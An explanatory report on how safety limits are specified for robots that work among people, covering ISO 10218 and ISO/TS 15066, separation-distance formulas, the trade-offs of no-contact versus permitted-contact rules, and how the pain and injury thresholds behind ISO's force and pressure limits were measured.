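# Specifying permitted contact and harm limits for robots that work among people

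## How robot safety moved from cages to permitted contact

Robots that work among people touch them, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the job requires it. A safety specification states what such a robot may and may not do or cause, precisely enough to be checked. For a traditional industrial robot, it could simply require a fence around the machine and forbid anyone to go inside while it ran. That rule does not suit a robot that hands over tools, helps someone dress or shares a workbench, and engineers have spent about the past fifteen years working out what to write instead.

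When a robot arm passes a screwdriver to a worker across a bench, the worker's fingers have to close on the screwdriver while the gripper still holds it, so a rule that kept hand and robot apart would rule out the task. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the gripper may touch the worker's fingers, forearm, or face if the worker leans in, and how hard. They also have to decide whether the arm may press the hand against the bench, which end of the screwdriver points at the worker, and whether the worker is a trained adult in gloves or anyone who happens to walk up.

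Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a safety claim should name the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. Without those details, nobody can check the claim. A push that is harmless to a mechanic's palm may not be safe near the head of a premature infant, which they give as an example of a case that needs separate evidence.

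### Hazard, harm, risk and severity

Machinery safety takes the settled definitions of its basic terms from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, harm is physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The IEC, ISO's counterpart for electrical equipment, lists "crushing hazard" and "cutting hazard" among its examples. In the handover, the gap between gripper and bench is close to the first, and the tip of the screwdriver is close to the second.

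An engineer can reduce risk by lowering either the probability of harm or its severity. A fence lowers the probability, because a person outside it cannot touch the robot's arm. Limiting the robot's force still allows occasional contact between hand and gripper, but makes that contact less severe.

An engineer setting such a limit needs a way to grade injuries. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) bases its severity classes on ISO 12100 and adds one, S0, for contact that leaves no injury.

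| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No visible injury | Pain that subsides, a dent in the skin that subsides |
| S1 | Minor and reversible, needs first aid | Damage to the layers of the skin |
| S2 | Reversible, needs professional medical care | Broken bone; damage to a tendon, ligament or muscle |
| S3 | Irreversible | Loss of a limb, severe damage to nerves and blood vessels |
| S4 | Fatal | Injury that causes imminent death |

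A layperson might draw the boundaries differently. S0 allows pain, provided it goes away, and a broken finger is only S2 because it heals. The classes also exclude probability, so a robot that breaks a finger every week and one that does so once in ten years both belong in S2, though the first poses a much greater risk.

### From the fence to the contact limit

Fences took up floor space and also limited the jobs robots could do. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, notes that robot installations traditionally kept operators out while the robot was active, so many jobs that needed a person could not use robots.

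The 2011 two-part version of ISO 10218, ISO's main standard for industrial robots, discussed people and robots working together, but it did not go far enough for the companies that wanted to try it. ISO then produced ISO/TS 15066, a "technical specification", which ranks below a full standard. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the responsible ISO working group, described it at a 2016 conference as "not quite ready for primetime", according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016). It added a table of the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each region of the body (the numbers and the experiments behind them come later). ISO warned in the text that it expected the values to change in future editions.

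By then manufacturers were selling "collaborative robots", or cobots, which were light arms with rounded edges and sensors for detecting contact. The name misleadingly suggested that safety was a property of the machine. In 2016 Nelson Shea gave the counterexample of a weak, force-limited robot handling a knife, which she said was not an acceptable collaborative application. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people who believe a cobot is safe by design put too few controls around it.

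The revision of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). ISO (2025) dropped the term "collaborative robot", and only an application can now qualify as collaborative. Part 1 of the standard covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers the application, which includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. ISO illustrates the difference with a robot that carries a small hot metal bolt and one that carries a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is the dangerous load, even though it is smaller. In the handover, the screwdriver is also part of the application, so an integrator (the firm that installs the robot for a particular job) that swaps it for a knife has a new application to assess, even though the arm is the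 same.

Once an application has its safeguards, it is called a "robot cell". Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a cell need not have a fence. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

Zanella and colleagues report that ISO moved the contact limits for power and force limiting unchanged from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex M of Part 2. ISO labels that annex "informative", meaning guidance, while Annex L, on how far a robot must stay from a person, is "normative", meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow the annex. The difference is smaller than the labels suggest, since the main text has its own requirements for applications that permit contact and for checking biomechanical limits. ISO/TS 15066 still exists, and Nelson Shea expects it to become a standard in its own right.

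The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September 2026, added both parts of the revised standard to the list of standards that support the EU's Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity with the matching requirements of the directive. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive.

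All of this concerns working adults in industrial workplaces. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots from Part 2, so it does not cover the robot that helps someone dress. The end of this report discusses which standards might cover homes and humanoids.

### Ways of working beside a robot

ISO/TS 15066 had four modes of collaborative operation. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the operator leads the arm by hand. The other two are speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the 2025 revision no longer counts the monitored stop as a collaborative capability, which leaves three.

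Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot at least a protective separation distance away from people. ISO defines this as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part of the robot system and any person in the workspace. The distance can be fixed or variable. Sensors track the worker, and the robot slows as the gap closes and stops before the gap falls below the permitted distance. The robot can still hand over a screwdriver by bringing it to an agreed spot and stopping before the worker takes it from the gripper.

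Under power and force limiting, the arm may still be moving when the worker's hand reaches it. Contact can happen, but its force and pressure must stay under the limits for the part of the body involved. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the risk assessment first identifies the contacts that could occur, and the integrator then sets the force and pressure parameters to match. Zanella and colleagues describe power and force limiting as the only mode that accounts for physical interaction. In hand guiding the worker touches the arm too, but deliberately, to steer it. One cell can combine modes, for instance by letting the arm move fast while the worker is far away and limiting its force once the worker comes close.

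### What happens when robot and hand meet

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. Ferraro and colleagues work through an example using Class I, a class for very weak robots in Part 1 of the revised standard. A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving mass, cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second and cannot push with more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Over half a square centimetre, 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. Over the 1.4 square centimetres of the metal probe that University of Mainz researchers used to measure pain, it produces about 36. Through the tip of a screwdriver, the pressure would be many times higher than either.

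So a specification needs limits on both pressure and force. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that pressure limits matter most when the edge of a tool or workpiece touches a person, and force limits matter most when a broad or padded surface does.

A moving arm also has kinetic energy, equal to half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The mass in that formula is the arm's effective mass, which is the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact, rather than its total mass. Effective mass changes with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow, much as a door feels much heavier when pushed near the hinge than at the handle. For a widely used research arm made by Franka Emika, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*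 (2024) gives a typical effective mass of 3 to 6 kg and a top speed of 2 metres per second. At that speed, the arm's kinetic energy is 6 to 12 joules. At 250 millimetres per second, it is less than 0.2 joules.

The part of the person's body that is struck also has an effective mass. Kirschner and colleagues take their values from ISO's standard: 0.6 kg for the hand, 2 kg for the lower arm and 3 kg for the upper arm. Because the hand is light, it moves away when struck in free air, and its tissue absorbs only part of the energy. The tissue absorbs more when the hand is flat on a bench and can't move away.

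ISO defines contact between a robot and a person as transient if the body part can recoil or retract, and as quasi-static if the robot can clamp it against something else in the cell. If a gripper bumps a worker's knuckles in mid-air and the hand jerks back, the contact is transient, but if the gripper holds the hand against the bench, it is quasi-static. Zanella and colleagues add a time limit from ISO/TS 15066, under which transient contact lasts less than half a second. The permitted loads are higher for transient contact because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one.

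How long a contact lasts and whether the body part can recoil are separate properties, which makes some contacts hard to classify. If the arm strikes a hand resting on the bench and springs back at once, the contact is transient by duration but not by ISO's wording, because the hand could not recoil. The classification decides which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) treats "constrained" contact (no recoil possible) independently of the phase of the force. Under that scheme, an arm that keeps pushing a free hand along is making quasi-static contact without clamping it. According to Zanella and colleagues, a typical collision includes both phases, starting with a brief impact and continuing as sustained pressing, so a specification that covers only the first half-second misses part of the event.

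### When nobody fixes the task in advance

Everything above depends on someone knowing beforehand what the robot will do. The integrator of the screwdriver cell knows the tool, path, bench and workforce, and can go through the possible contacts one by one. ISO's Part 2 depends on that knowledge because it covers intended use and misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee.

Robots run by general learned models do not fit this well. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movement without an engineer writing out the path. If a worker asks for something to open a box with, the arm might pick up a screwdriver, scissors or a knife from a bench that nobody has inventoried. Developers want robots that can do many different tasks. A caption in The Robot Report about Skild AI, which builds a general-purpose model for robots, describes its machines cleaning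 curtains, loading a dishwasher and cooking an egg. Pagliarani and colleagues name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies building robots for spaces that people occupy.

Part of the older approach still works. An arm that is physically unable to push harder than 50 newtons stays within that limit whatever instruction it receives and whatever model produces the movement. Limits on mass, speed and force therefore carry over from task to task for contact with the arm's own blunt surfaces. They are much less useful for objects in the gripper. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the blunt-impact data in ISO's standard do not extend to edged or pointed objects, so an arm that is well within its limits with an empty gripper may be dangerous at the same speed when it holds scissors. The integrator also cannot know in advance whose hand the robot will touch, or what will be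 behind that hand.

Pagliarani and colleagues want any evaluation to begin by defining which interactions it covers. I can see two ways to do that for a general robot. The developer can restrict the robot to tools and tasks that somebody has already assessed, but this removes much of the reason for using a general model. Or the engineer can write the limits as conditions for the robot to check while it works, such as a lower speed whenever it holds something pointed. This moves part of the risk assessment from an engineer before installation to the robot's perception during use, where mistaking a knife for a ruler becomes a safety failure.

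Pagliarani and colleagues propose a guard against such mistakes. The robot makes a pessimistic estimate of each action's safety margin and acts only if the estimate is above zero. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback that its designers have defined. Engineers then have to compare the estimates with trial results, because a robot that has high confidence in a wrong belief about the object in its gripper will also compute a margin well above zero.

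## Why a rule of no contact is both too strict and too weak

The simplest safety margin a robot can compute is its distance from the nearest person. A no-contact rule sets a minimum for that distance. If d(t) is the shortest gap between any part of the robot and any part of a person at time t, the rule is:

d(t) > d₀ at every time t

Here d₀ is zero, or larger if the engineer wants a buffer. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe physical safety more generally as staying out of an unsafe set of physical states. They credit this compact formulation with decades of progress in control theory and motion planning. Under a no-contact rule, the unsafe set contains every arrangement of robot and person in which the gap is too small.

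The rule also has practical advantages. Two inspectors with the same recording will agree on whether the robot broke it. The engineer has to know how quickly the robot stops and how accurate its sensors are, and can measure both without hurting anyone. Nobody has to find out how much force a wrist can bear. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams that triggers a signal when something crosses it, can enforce the rule without identifying what crossed.

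### How much distance a moving robot needs

A robot cannot stop instantly, so checking the current gap is not enough. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the gap may shrink considerably while the robot brakes, and its controller therefore predicts the smallest gap over the whole braking manoeuvre. ISO's formula for speed and separation monitoring adds up the movements that can happen before the robot comes to rest. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

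Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective separation distance. Sh is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the formula uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

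Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.05 metres before it brakes and 0.075 metres while braking. To avoid contact, the two must therefore start at least 0.765 metres apart, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small commercial arm with the same two speeds.

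More than four-fifths of the 0.765 metres comes from the worker's walking. The allowance for reach, C, can also be large. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A 30-millimetre curtain adds 128 millimetres, which brings the distance in the example to about 0.89 metres.

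An engineer can also run the calculation backwards, from the gap to the highest speed the robot may have. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives this limit:

v ≤ √(vh² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − vh

In this formula, vh is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T is its reaction time and S is the current gap. The table applies the limit to the same arm, with C set to zero. For gaps under half a metre, it uses 2 metres per second as the person's speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives this as the standard's assumption at close range.

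| Gap between arm and worker | Highest permitted speed towards the worker |
|---|---|
| 0.77 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.08 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 |

The arm has to be still by the time the worker is 20 centimetres away, so the worker can touch it only after it has stopped. That is fine for handing over a screwdriver. But the formula assumes that the worker might lunge at any moment, so the arm also stops for a worker who stands 20 centimetres away with their hands in their pockets, and it stays stopped until they move back.

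Many cells use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. Better sensing can shrink the distances. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away, provided sensors continuously measure the person's pose. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in an eighth of a second, so the robot has to detect the movement and stop within that time.

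### Tasks that consist of contact

Better sensing can't make a no-contact rule workable when the task itself is to touch someone. A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed, washes their back or guides their hand through an exercise is in contact with them for as long as the job lasts, so any required minimum distance above zero rules out the job.

Dressing is the case researchers have studied most closely. In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) note that an armhole is small, so the robot has to stay close to the arm it is dressing. They call avoiding the arm "nearly impossible" and warn that a planner that treats every touch as unsafe may freeze.

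Dressing robots therefore need a different kind of limit. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) requires the force the garment exerts on the person to stay below a threshold at every time step. The robot estimates this force with a sensor at its gripper. The method assumes the person holds their arm still. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) focuses on two problems, snagged garments and discomfort. When the robot detects excessive force, it either asks the user through a chatbot what to do or changes its path. If the user reports discomfort, the robot slows down and, if necessary, abandons the task.

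The no-contact rule is also too weak, because a robot can injure someone without touching them. If its gripper snags a sleeve, it could wrench the person's shoulder through the cloth while staying ten centimetres from the skin. A rule about the gap between robot and body would permit that. Counting the sleeve as part of the robot would prohibit it, but would again forbid the robot from helping people dress.

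### Robots that freeze

The no-contact rule causes problems even in tasks that need no touching. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in mobile robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, even though a usable path usually exists.

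A planner that is unsure where someone will be in three seconds has to avoid everywhere they might be, and with enough people those areas cover the floor. Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better prediction would not solve the problem. In his example, people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. A planner that knew their exact paths would still find no gap, and would send the robot around the whole group even if they were willing to let it through. Human pedestrians get through crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed does not account for this.

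*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports 488 runs in which a robot tried to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for a planner that modelled people and the robot as making room for each other.

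They also tried a cautious planner that drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe. It obeyed the no-contact rule best, with no unsafe runs, but it could not cross a busy room because it stopped moving forward when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers deliberately limited this planner to straight-line motion. They also acknowledge that the operator, who stayed within a few metres of the robot, probably influenced the crowd.

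Freezing has since become less of a problem. The robot in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicted where it was likely to freeze and steered around those areas, which cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports no significant collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a crowded science museum during a holiday, where the robot often had to get around about ten people. A supervisor walked with the robot, which drove itself only while the supervisor held its handle.

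But a planner that relies on people to make room cannot guarantee that it will keep its distance, because the distance depends partly on what they do. *TASC* (2026) makes this criticism of a standard method called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, which assumes that each party does half the avoiding. Pedestrians do not reliably do their half, and the method fails when they don't.

Factory arms have a milder version of the problem. Himmelsbach and colleagues observe that the zone monitored around an arm often extends into a walkway, and that the usual sensors cannot tell a worker from a driverless cart, so the arm slows or stops for both. They propose using thermal cameras to recognise people, so that the arm can keep a smaller distance from machines.

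### Why nobody can rule out contact

Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot can do to remain safe if a person suddenly runs into it while it is standing still. The robot can do nothing to keep the gap between them above zero, because the gap depends on how both move and the robot controls only its own movement.

Speed and separation monitoring avoids this difficulty by requiring only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it. Meeting even this requirement depends on the assumed walking speed. Suppose a worker runs at 3 metres per second towards the arm in the example, which starts to react when the gap is 0.765 metres. The worker reaches the arm about 0.22 seconds later, while it is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second. The engineer could assume a running speed instead, but the arm would then stop for people much farther away.

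Stopping is also harder for some robots than for others. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* works behind a light curtain, but its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The study could only use the worst stopping time measured. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, adding its speed to the person's, so the study restricts the robot's route and speed. It does not present the resulting safety distance as certified.

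Stopping does not always make a robot harmless either. *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (Paez-Granados, Gupta and Billard, 2022) argues that pedestrians do not expect a robot to freeze in a moving crowd and may stumble over it. The rule also does not protect people the robot fails to detect. The robot in the *HiCrowd* trials, for instance, had one forward-facing camera and could not see people beside or behind it.

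### What a distance does not measure

Some contact will happen, so its severity matters, but the no-contact rule does not distinguish mild contact from severe contact. A padded forearm that brushes a sleeve at five centimetres per second breaks the rule, and so does a steel bracket that hits someone's temple at two metres per second. Rounding the bracket's edges or making the arm lighter does not bring the robot any closer to compliance. When a collision becomes unavoidable, the rule provides no basis for programming the controller to hit a shoulder rather than a face.

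Li and colleagues find the same gap in how engineers divide up the software. Most motion planners try to avoid all collisions. A separate compliant controller, which makes the arm yield when pushed, softens any that still happen. The planner usually doesn't account for this softening, so it treats even a gentle touch as something it must always avoid.

Whatever the value of d₀, a robot can also keep its distance from everyone and still create a danger. For example, it could leave a blanket on a space heater, a case that Sinha and colleagues mention.

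### Where separation is still the right rule

A no-contact rule still makes sense for some robots, such as a fenced welding robot. Some machines are so heavy or fast that contact would be unacceptable at any useful working speed. Bricher and Müller note that most industrial robots for heavy payloads lack the sensors needed to limit force. Keeping people away is also safer for a sharp tool that nobody has assessed, because the limits for blunt contact do not cover it.

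Separation also requires less from the sensors. The robot only has to detect that something is there, whereas applying a limit that varies by body region requires it to distinguish a hand from a throat before contact. If dust, clutter or poor lighting makes it hard to locate a person's limbs, a light curtain at the edge of the cell may still work. Separation also has a clear advantage where injury data are missing, as for small children, because it does not depend on those data.

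Pagliarani and colleagues, who want robots to be able to touch people, accept that separation and speed limits remain essential in industrial work. They object to applying them so conservatively that useful contact becomes impossible. I think they draw the line in the right place, because separation is a good default but should not be the whole specification.

### Keeping apart by default and permitting listed contacts

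The obvious repair is a combined rule, under which the robot keeps its distance except for contacts that the specification lists, each with its own limit. Li and colleagues give a formal version of part of this. They count a state as safe if the robot is not touching the person, or if any impact would be mild enough. They measure the impact as:

Ω = (1 + e) × |vR − vH| ÷ (1/mR + 1/mH)

The v terms are the velocities of the robot and person, the m terms are their masses, and e describes how strongly the two bounce apart, with zero for no bounce. Ω is an impulse, or force multiplied by time. If a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg meets a 0.6 kg hand at 0.25 metres per second without bouncing, Ω is about 0.13 newton-seconds. If the hand and robot move at the same velocity, Ω is zero, so the robot can stay in contact with a moving arm as it pulls on a sleeve. In a simulated reaching task and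 a real dressing task, Li and colleagues found that this definition made the robot significantly more efficient without sacrificing safety as they define it.

The rule from Li and colleagues is more permissive than a default of keeping apart, because it treats avoiding a person and bumping into them gently as equally acceptable. A robot could nudge a worker all day without breaking the rule. Li and colleagues cite an earlier definition by Lasota and colleagues, under which the robot must avoid collisions whenever possible and a safe impact is acceptable only when contact is required or unavoidable. This is closer to what most people would want from a robot working beside them.

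*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows that engineers can combine the two approaches because each one limits the robot's speed. Suppose the force limits for a worker's hand allow the arm in the table to move at 0.25 metres per second. Separation alone would slow it to 0.15 metres per second at a gap of 40 centimetres and stop it at 20. Under the combined rule, it could continue at 0.25 metres per second until it touched the hand. Bricher and Müller built a system that works this way, and in a screwdriving task it cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study with few subjects, and the system is not certified.

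The combined rule works well for tasks that require contact, because the specification can list "sleeve on forearm" with a maximum force. It also accounts for the severity of harm, but this requires injury data, which the distance rule does not need.

Allowing gentle contact also helps with freezing, because it gives the robot more ways forward. Paez-Granados and colleagues demonstrated this with a standing wheelchair that has a force-sensing bumper. When the chair bumps into a pedestrian, it limits its pushing force and slides around them. At speeds below 1 metre per second, the contact force stayed within 9 newtons of the chosen limit. They note that no equivalent of ISO/TS 15066 existed for collisions with light vehicles, so they had to choose that limit themselves.

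A collision in which a person runs into a stationary robot is still a problem, because Ω depends on relative velocity. At 3 metres per second, Ω is twelve times as high as in the example above, even though the robot isn't moving. Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people near a stopped robot will not injure themselves. A specification could instead limit only what the robot contributes, such as its speed, pushing force and the sharpness of its surfaces.

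The rule could also set a minimum probability of staying safe. Li and colleagues require the robot to stay safe for its entire operating time with at least a chosen probability, which is much stricter than requiring that probability at each time step. If a robot takes ten steps a second and has a 99.9% chance of being safe at each step, it has about a 45% chance of at least one violation within a minute, assuming the steps are independent.

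The combined rule also does not cover dangers that do not involve touching a person, such as the blanket on the heater, so these need their own conditions. To use the list of permitted contacts, the robot must determine whether the contact it senses is on it. A worker's hand pulling on a screwdriver and a hand trapped behind it may produce similar forces at the gripper. Pagliarani and colleagues point to learned tactile features that can help distinguish intended contact from a collision. If the robot cannot distinguish the two, the specification should require it to apply the limit for the more dangerous one.

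## How pain and injury limits are measured

A rule that permits some contact has to state how hard the robot may press or strike. For blunt surfaces, researchers find this limit in two main ways. They press on volunteers until it starts to hurt, or they work out how much load causes an injury from accidents, cadavers and crash-test dummies. ISO's table of limits combines the two approaches, so some of its limits are meant to prevent pain and others to prevent injury.

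### The Mainz experiment

ISO's pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella organisation of Germany's workplace accident insurers, paid for it after a literature review found no systematic measurements of pressure pain across the body. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 100 healthy adults and 29 places on the body. It defines the pain threshold as the lowest force or pressure that a person perceives as painful.

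The volunteer sat or stood while supports held the body part still. A motor pushed a square probe with rounded edges straight into the skin. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most sites, but by only 2 at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle. When the feeling of pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew. The researchers tested each site three times, making 87 tests for a man and 84 for a woman, since they didn't test the chest muscle in women. They also left out the eyes and larynx as too risky, and the feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes.

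The force at which pain began depended heavily on where on the body it was applied. The median was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the tip of the index finger.

A thin film on the probe measured how the pressure varied across its face. Most of the force went through the corners and edges, especially over soft tissue, and some volunteers could tell that the pain was where the pressure peaked. The film could not cover the corners, so the researchers estimated the pressure there by extrapolating from neighbouring sensors. Many of the peak pressures are therefore partly modelled.

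These peaks are much higher than the average pressure under the probe, whose face was 14 millimetres square, or about 1.9 square centimetres. On the breastbone, the median volunteer felt pain at 35 newtons, which is an average of about 18 newtons per square centimetre, but the median peak was 95 newtons per square centimetre. ISO's limits apply to the peak, so an engineer who divides force by area and compares the result with the limit will greatly underestimate how severe the contact is. Ferraro and colleagues give the probe's area as 1.4 square centimetres, but 1.4 centimetres is the length of a side, so the average pressure in their 50-newton example should be about 26 newtons per square centimetre.

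### From volunteers' pain to ISO's limits

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) reproduces the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and explains how they were derived. Each pressure limit is the third quartile of the Mainz results for that body site, rounded to the nearest ten. At that pressure, three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain. The table compares the thresholds with the limits for slow or sustained contact at five sites. The hand values are for the non-dominant hand.

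| Site | Peak pressure at which half had felt pain (N/cm²) | Peak pressure at which three-quarters had (N/cm²) | ISO pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force at which three-quarters had felt pain (N) | ISO force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | 177 | 260 | 260 | 70 | 140 |
| Back of the hand | 141 | 193 | 190 | 56 | 140 |
| Breastbone | 95 | 116 | 120 | 49 | 140 |
| Middle of the forehead | 95 | 125 | 130 | 52 | 130 |
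| Chewing muscle (face) | 66 | 110 | 110 | 21 | 65 |

Contact at the ISO limits would have hurt most of the people in the experiment, even though ISO set those limits at the onset of pain.

The force limits are even further from the Mainz results. At all five sites in the table, the ISO limit is higher than the probe force at which even the least sensitive volunteer felt pain. On the breastbone, for example, the limit is 140 newtons, and the highest threshold among the 100 volunteers was 133.

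A contact has to satisfy both limits, so that comparison looks worse than it is. A robot pushing with something as small as the Mainz probe would usually reach the pressure limit first. The force limit matters most for broad or padded surfaces, where DGUV says it is meant to protect deeper tissue and stop the robot from knocking someone over. The Mainz researchers did not press with broad pads, so their experiment cannot show whether 140 newtons through a pad would hurt.

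### The older accident-insurance limits

The force limits have a different origin because the German insurers needed limits before the Mainz results existed. Their research institute, then called BGIA and now IFA, published recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots in October 2009 as guidance for risk assessment under the EU's Machinery Directive (BGIA, 2009). It revised them in February 2011.

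The institute searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by mechanical loads. From these it set guideline values for impact force, clamping force and pressure in each region of a simple body model, then checked them with what DGUV calls "random tests in the laboratory". The values were meant to prevent injury but allowed pain. DGUV describes the tolerable outcome as strain on the skin and the tissue beneath it, without deep penetration or bleeding wounds. The definition rules out fractures and other damage to muscles and bones but allows bruising.

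ISO's force limits follow the same approach. DGUV says they come from the institute's review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of injuries below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Doctors and crash researchers use that scale to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal), so the limits are meant to prevent even grade 1 injuries.

ISO/TS 15066 bases its pressure limits on pain measurements and its force limits on injury estimates. But according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the specification's stated aim is that unintended contact must not cause stress beyond the onset of pain. The paper adds that the pressure limits strictly apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body, because the Mainz probe imitated that kind of contact.

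The committee knew that the table was incomplete. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German factory automation institute that has run several of the follow-up studies, describes most of the limits as provisional because no complete, verified set existed when ISO published them.

### Brief impacts

Zanella and colleagues point out that the Mainz experiment and the insurers' recommendations both covered only slow, sustained contact. For a brief impact, ISO doubles the permitted force and pressure. The limits for the back of the hand then rise from 140 to 280 newtons and from 190 to 380 newtons per square centimetre.

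DGUV takes its factor for short loads from two older publications, Yamada and colleagues (1997) on pain tolerance and Mewes and Mauser on crushing points in machinery. It says the literature supports a factor of at least two and usually more, which would make two a cautious choice. But using a single factor for the hand, chest, belly and thigh assumes that tolerance to short loads rises by the same proportion in very different tissues.

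DGUV's table gives no such increase for the skull, forehead and face. It doesn't explain why, but DGUV's design rules suggest a reason. The cell's layout must keep the robot away from the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and the robot must never touch sensitive areas such as the eyes or larynx. A higher limit for quick blows to the head would make little sense alongside those rules. There are also medical reasons for caution. Muttray and colleagues slowed their probe at the temple because the bone there is very thin and has little soft tissue over it. A blow can also injure the brain by accelerating the head, and pressing slowly on the skin can't test for that.

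Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer IFF have since tested impacts directly by striking volunteers with a pendulum and recording force, pressure and speed. Design World reports that the researchers stopped a volunteer's test at the first swelling or bruising, or when the volunteer reached their pain threshold. They used the results to derive curves of force against tissue deformation for 24 body sites.

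IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) turns those curves into limits for practical measuring devices. For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, its worked example gives 250 newtons, fairly close to ISO's doubled value of 280. For the arm it gives 150 newtons, while ISO's doubled values are 300 for the upper arm and 320 for the lower arm. Its pressure limits are also lower, at 205 newtons per square centimetre for the hand against ISO's doubled value of 380, and 145 for the arm against at least 360.

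Some of this gap comes from IFA's method. IFA smooths the pressure peaks, which lowers them, and its arm values assume a fairly soft measuring spring, which lowers the force. The table is also a beta version. Even so, IFA's force limit for brief impacts on the arm is no higher than ISO's limit for slow pressing, which is evidence against doubling the slow-pressing limit for brief impacts on every part of the body.

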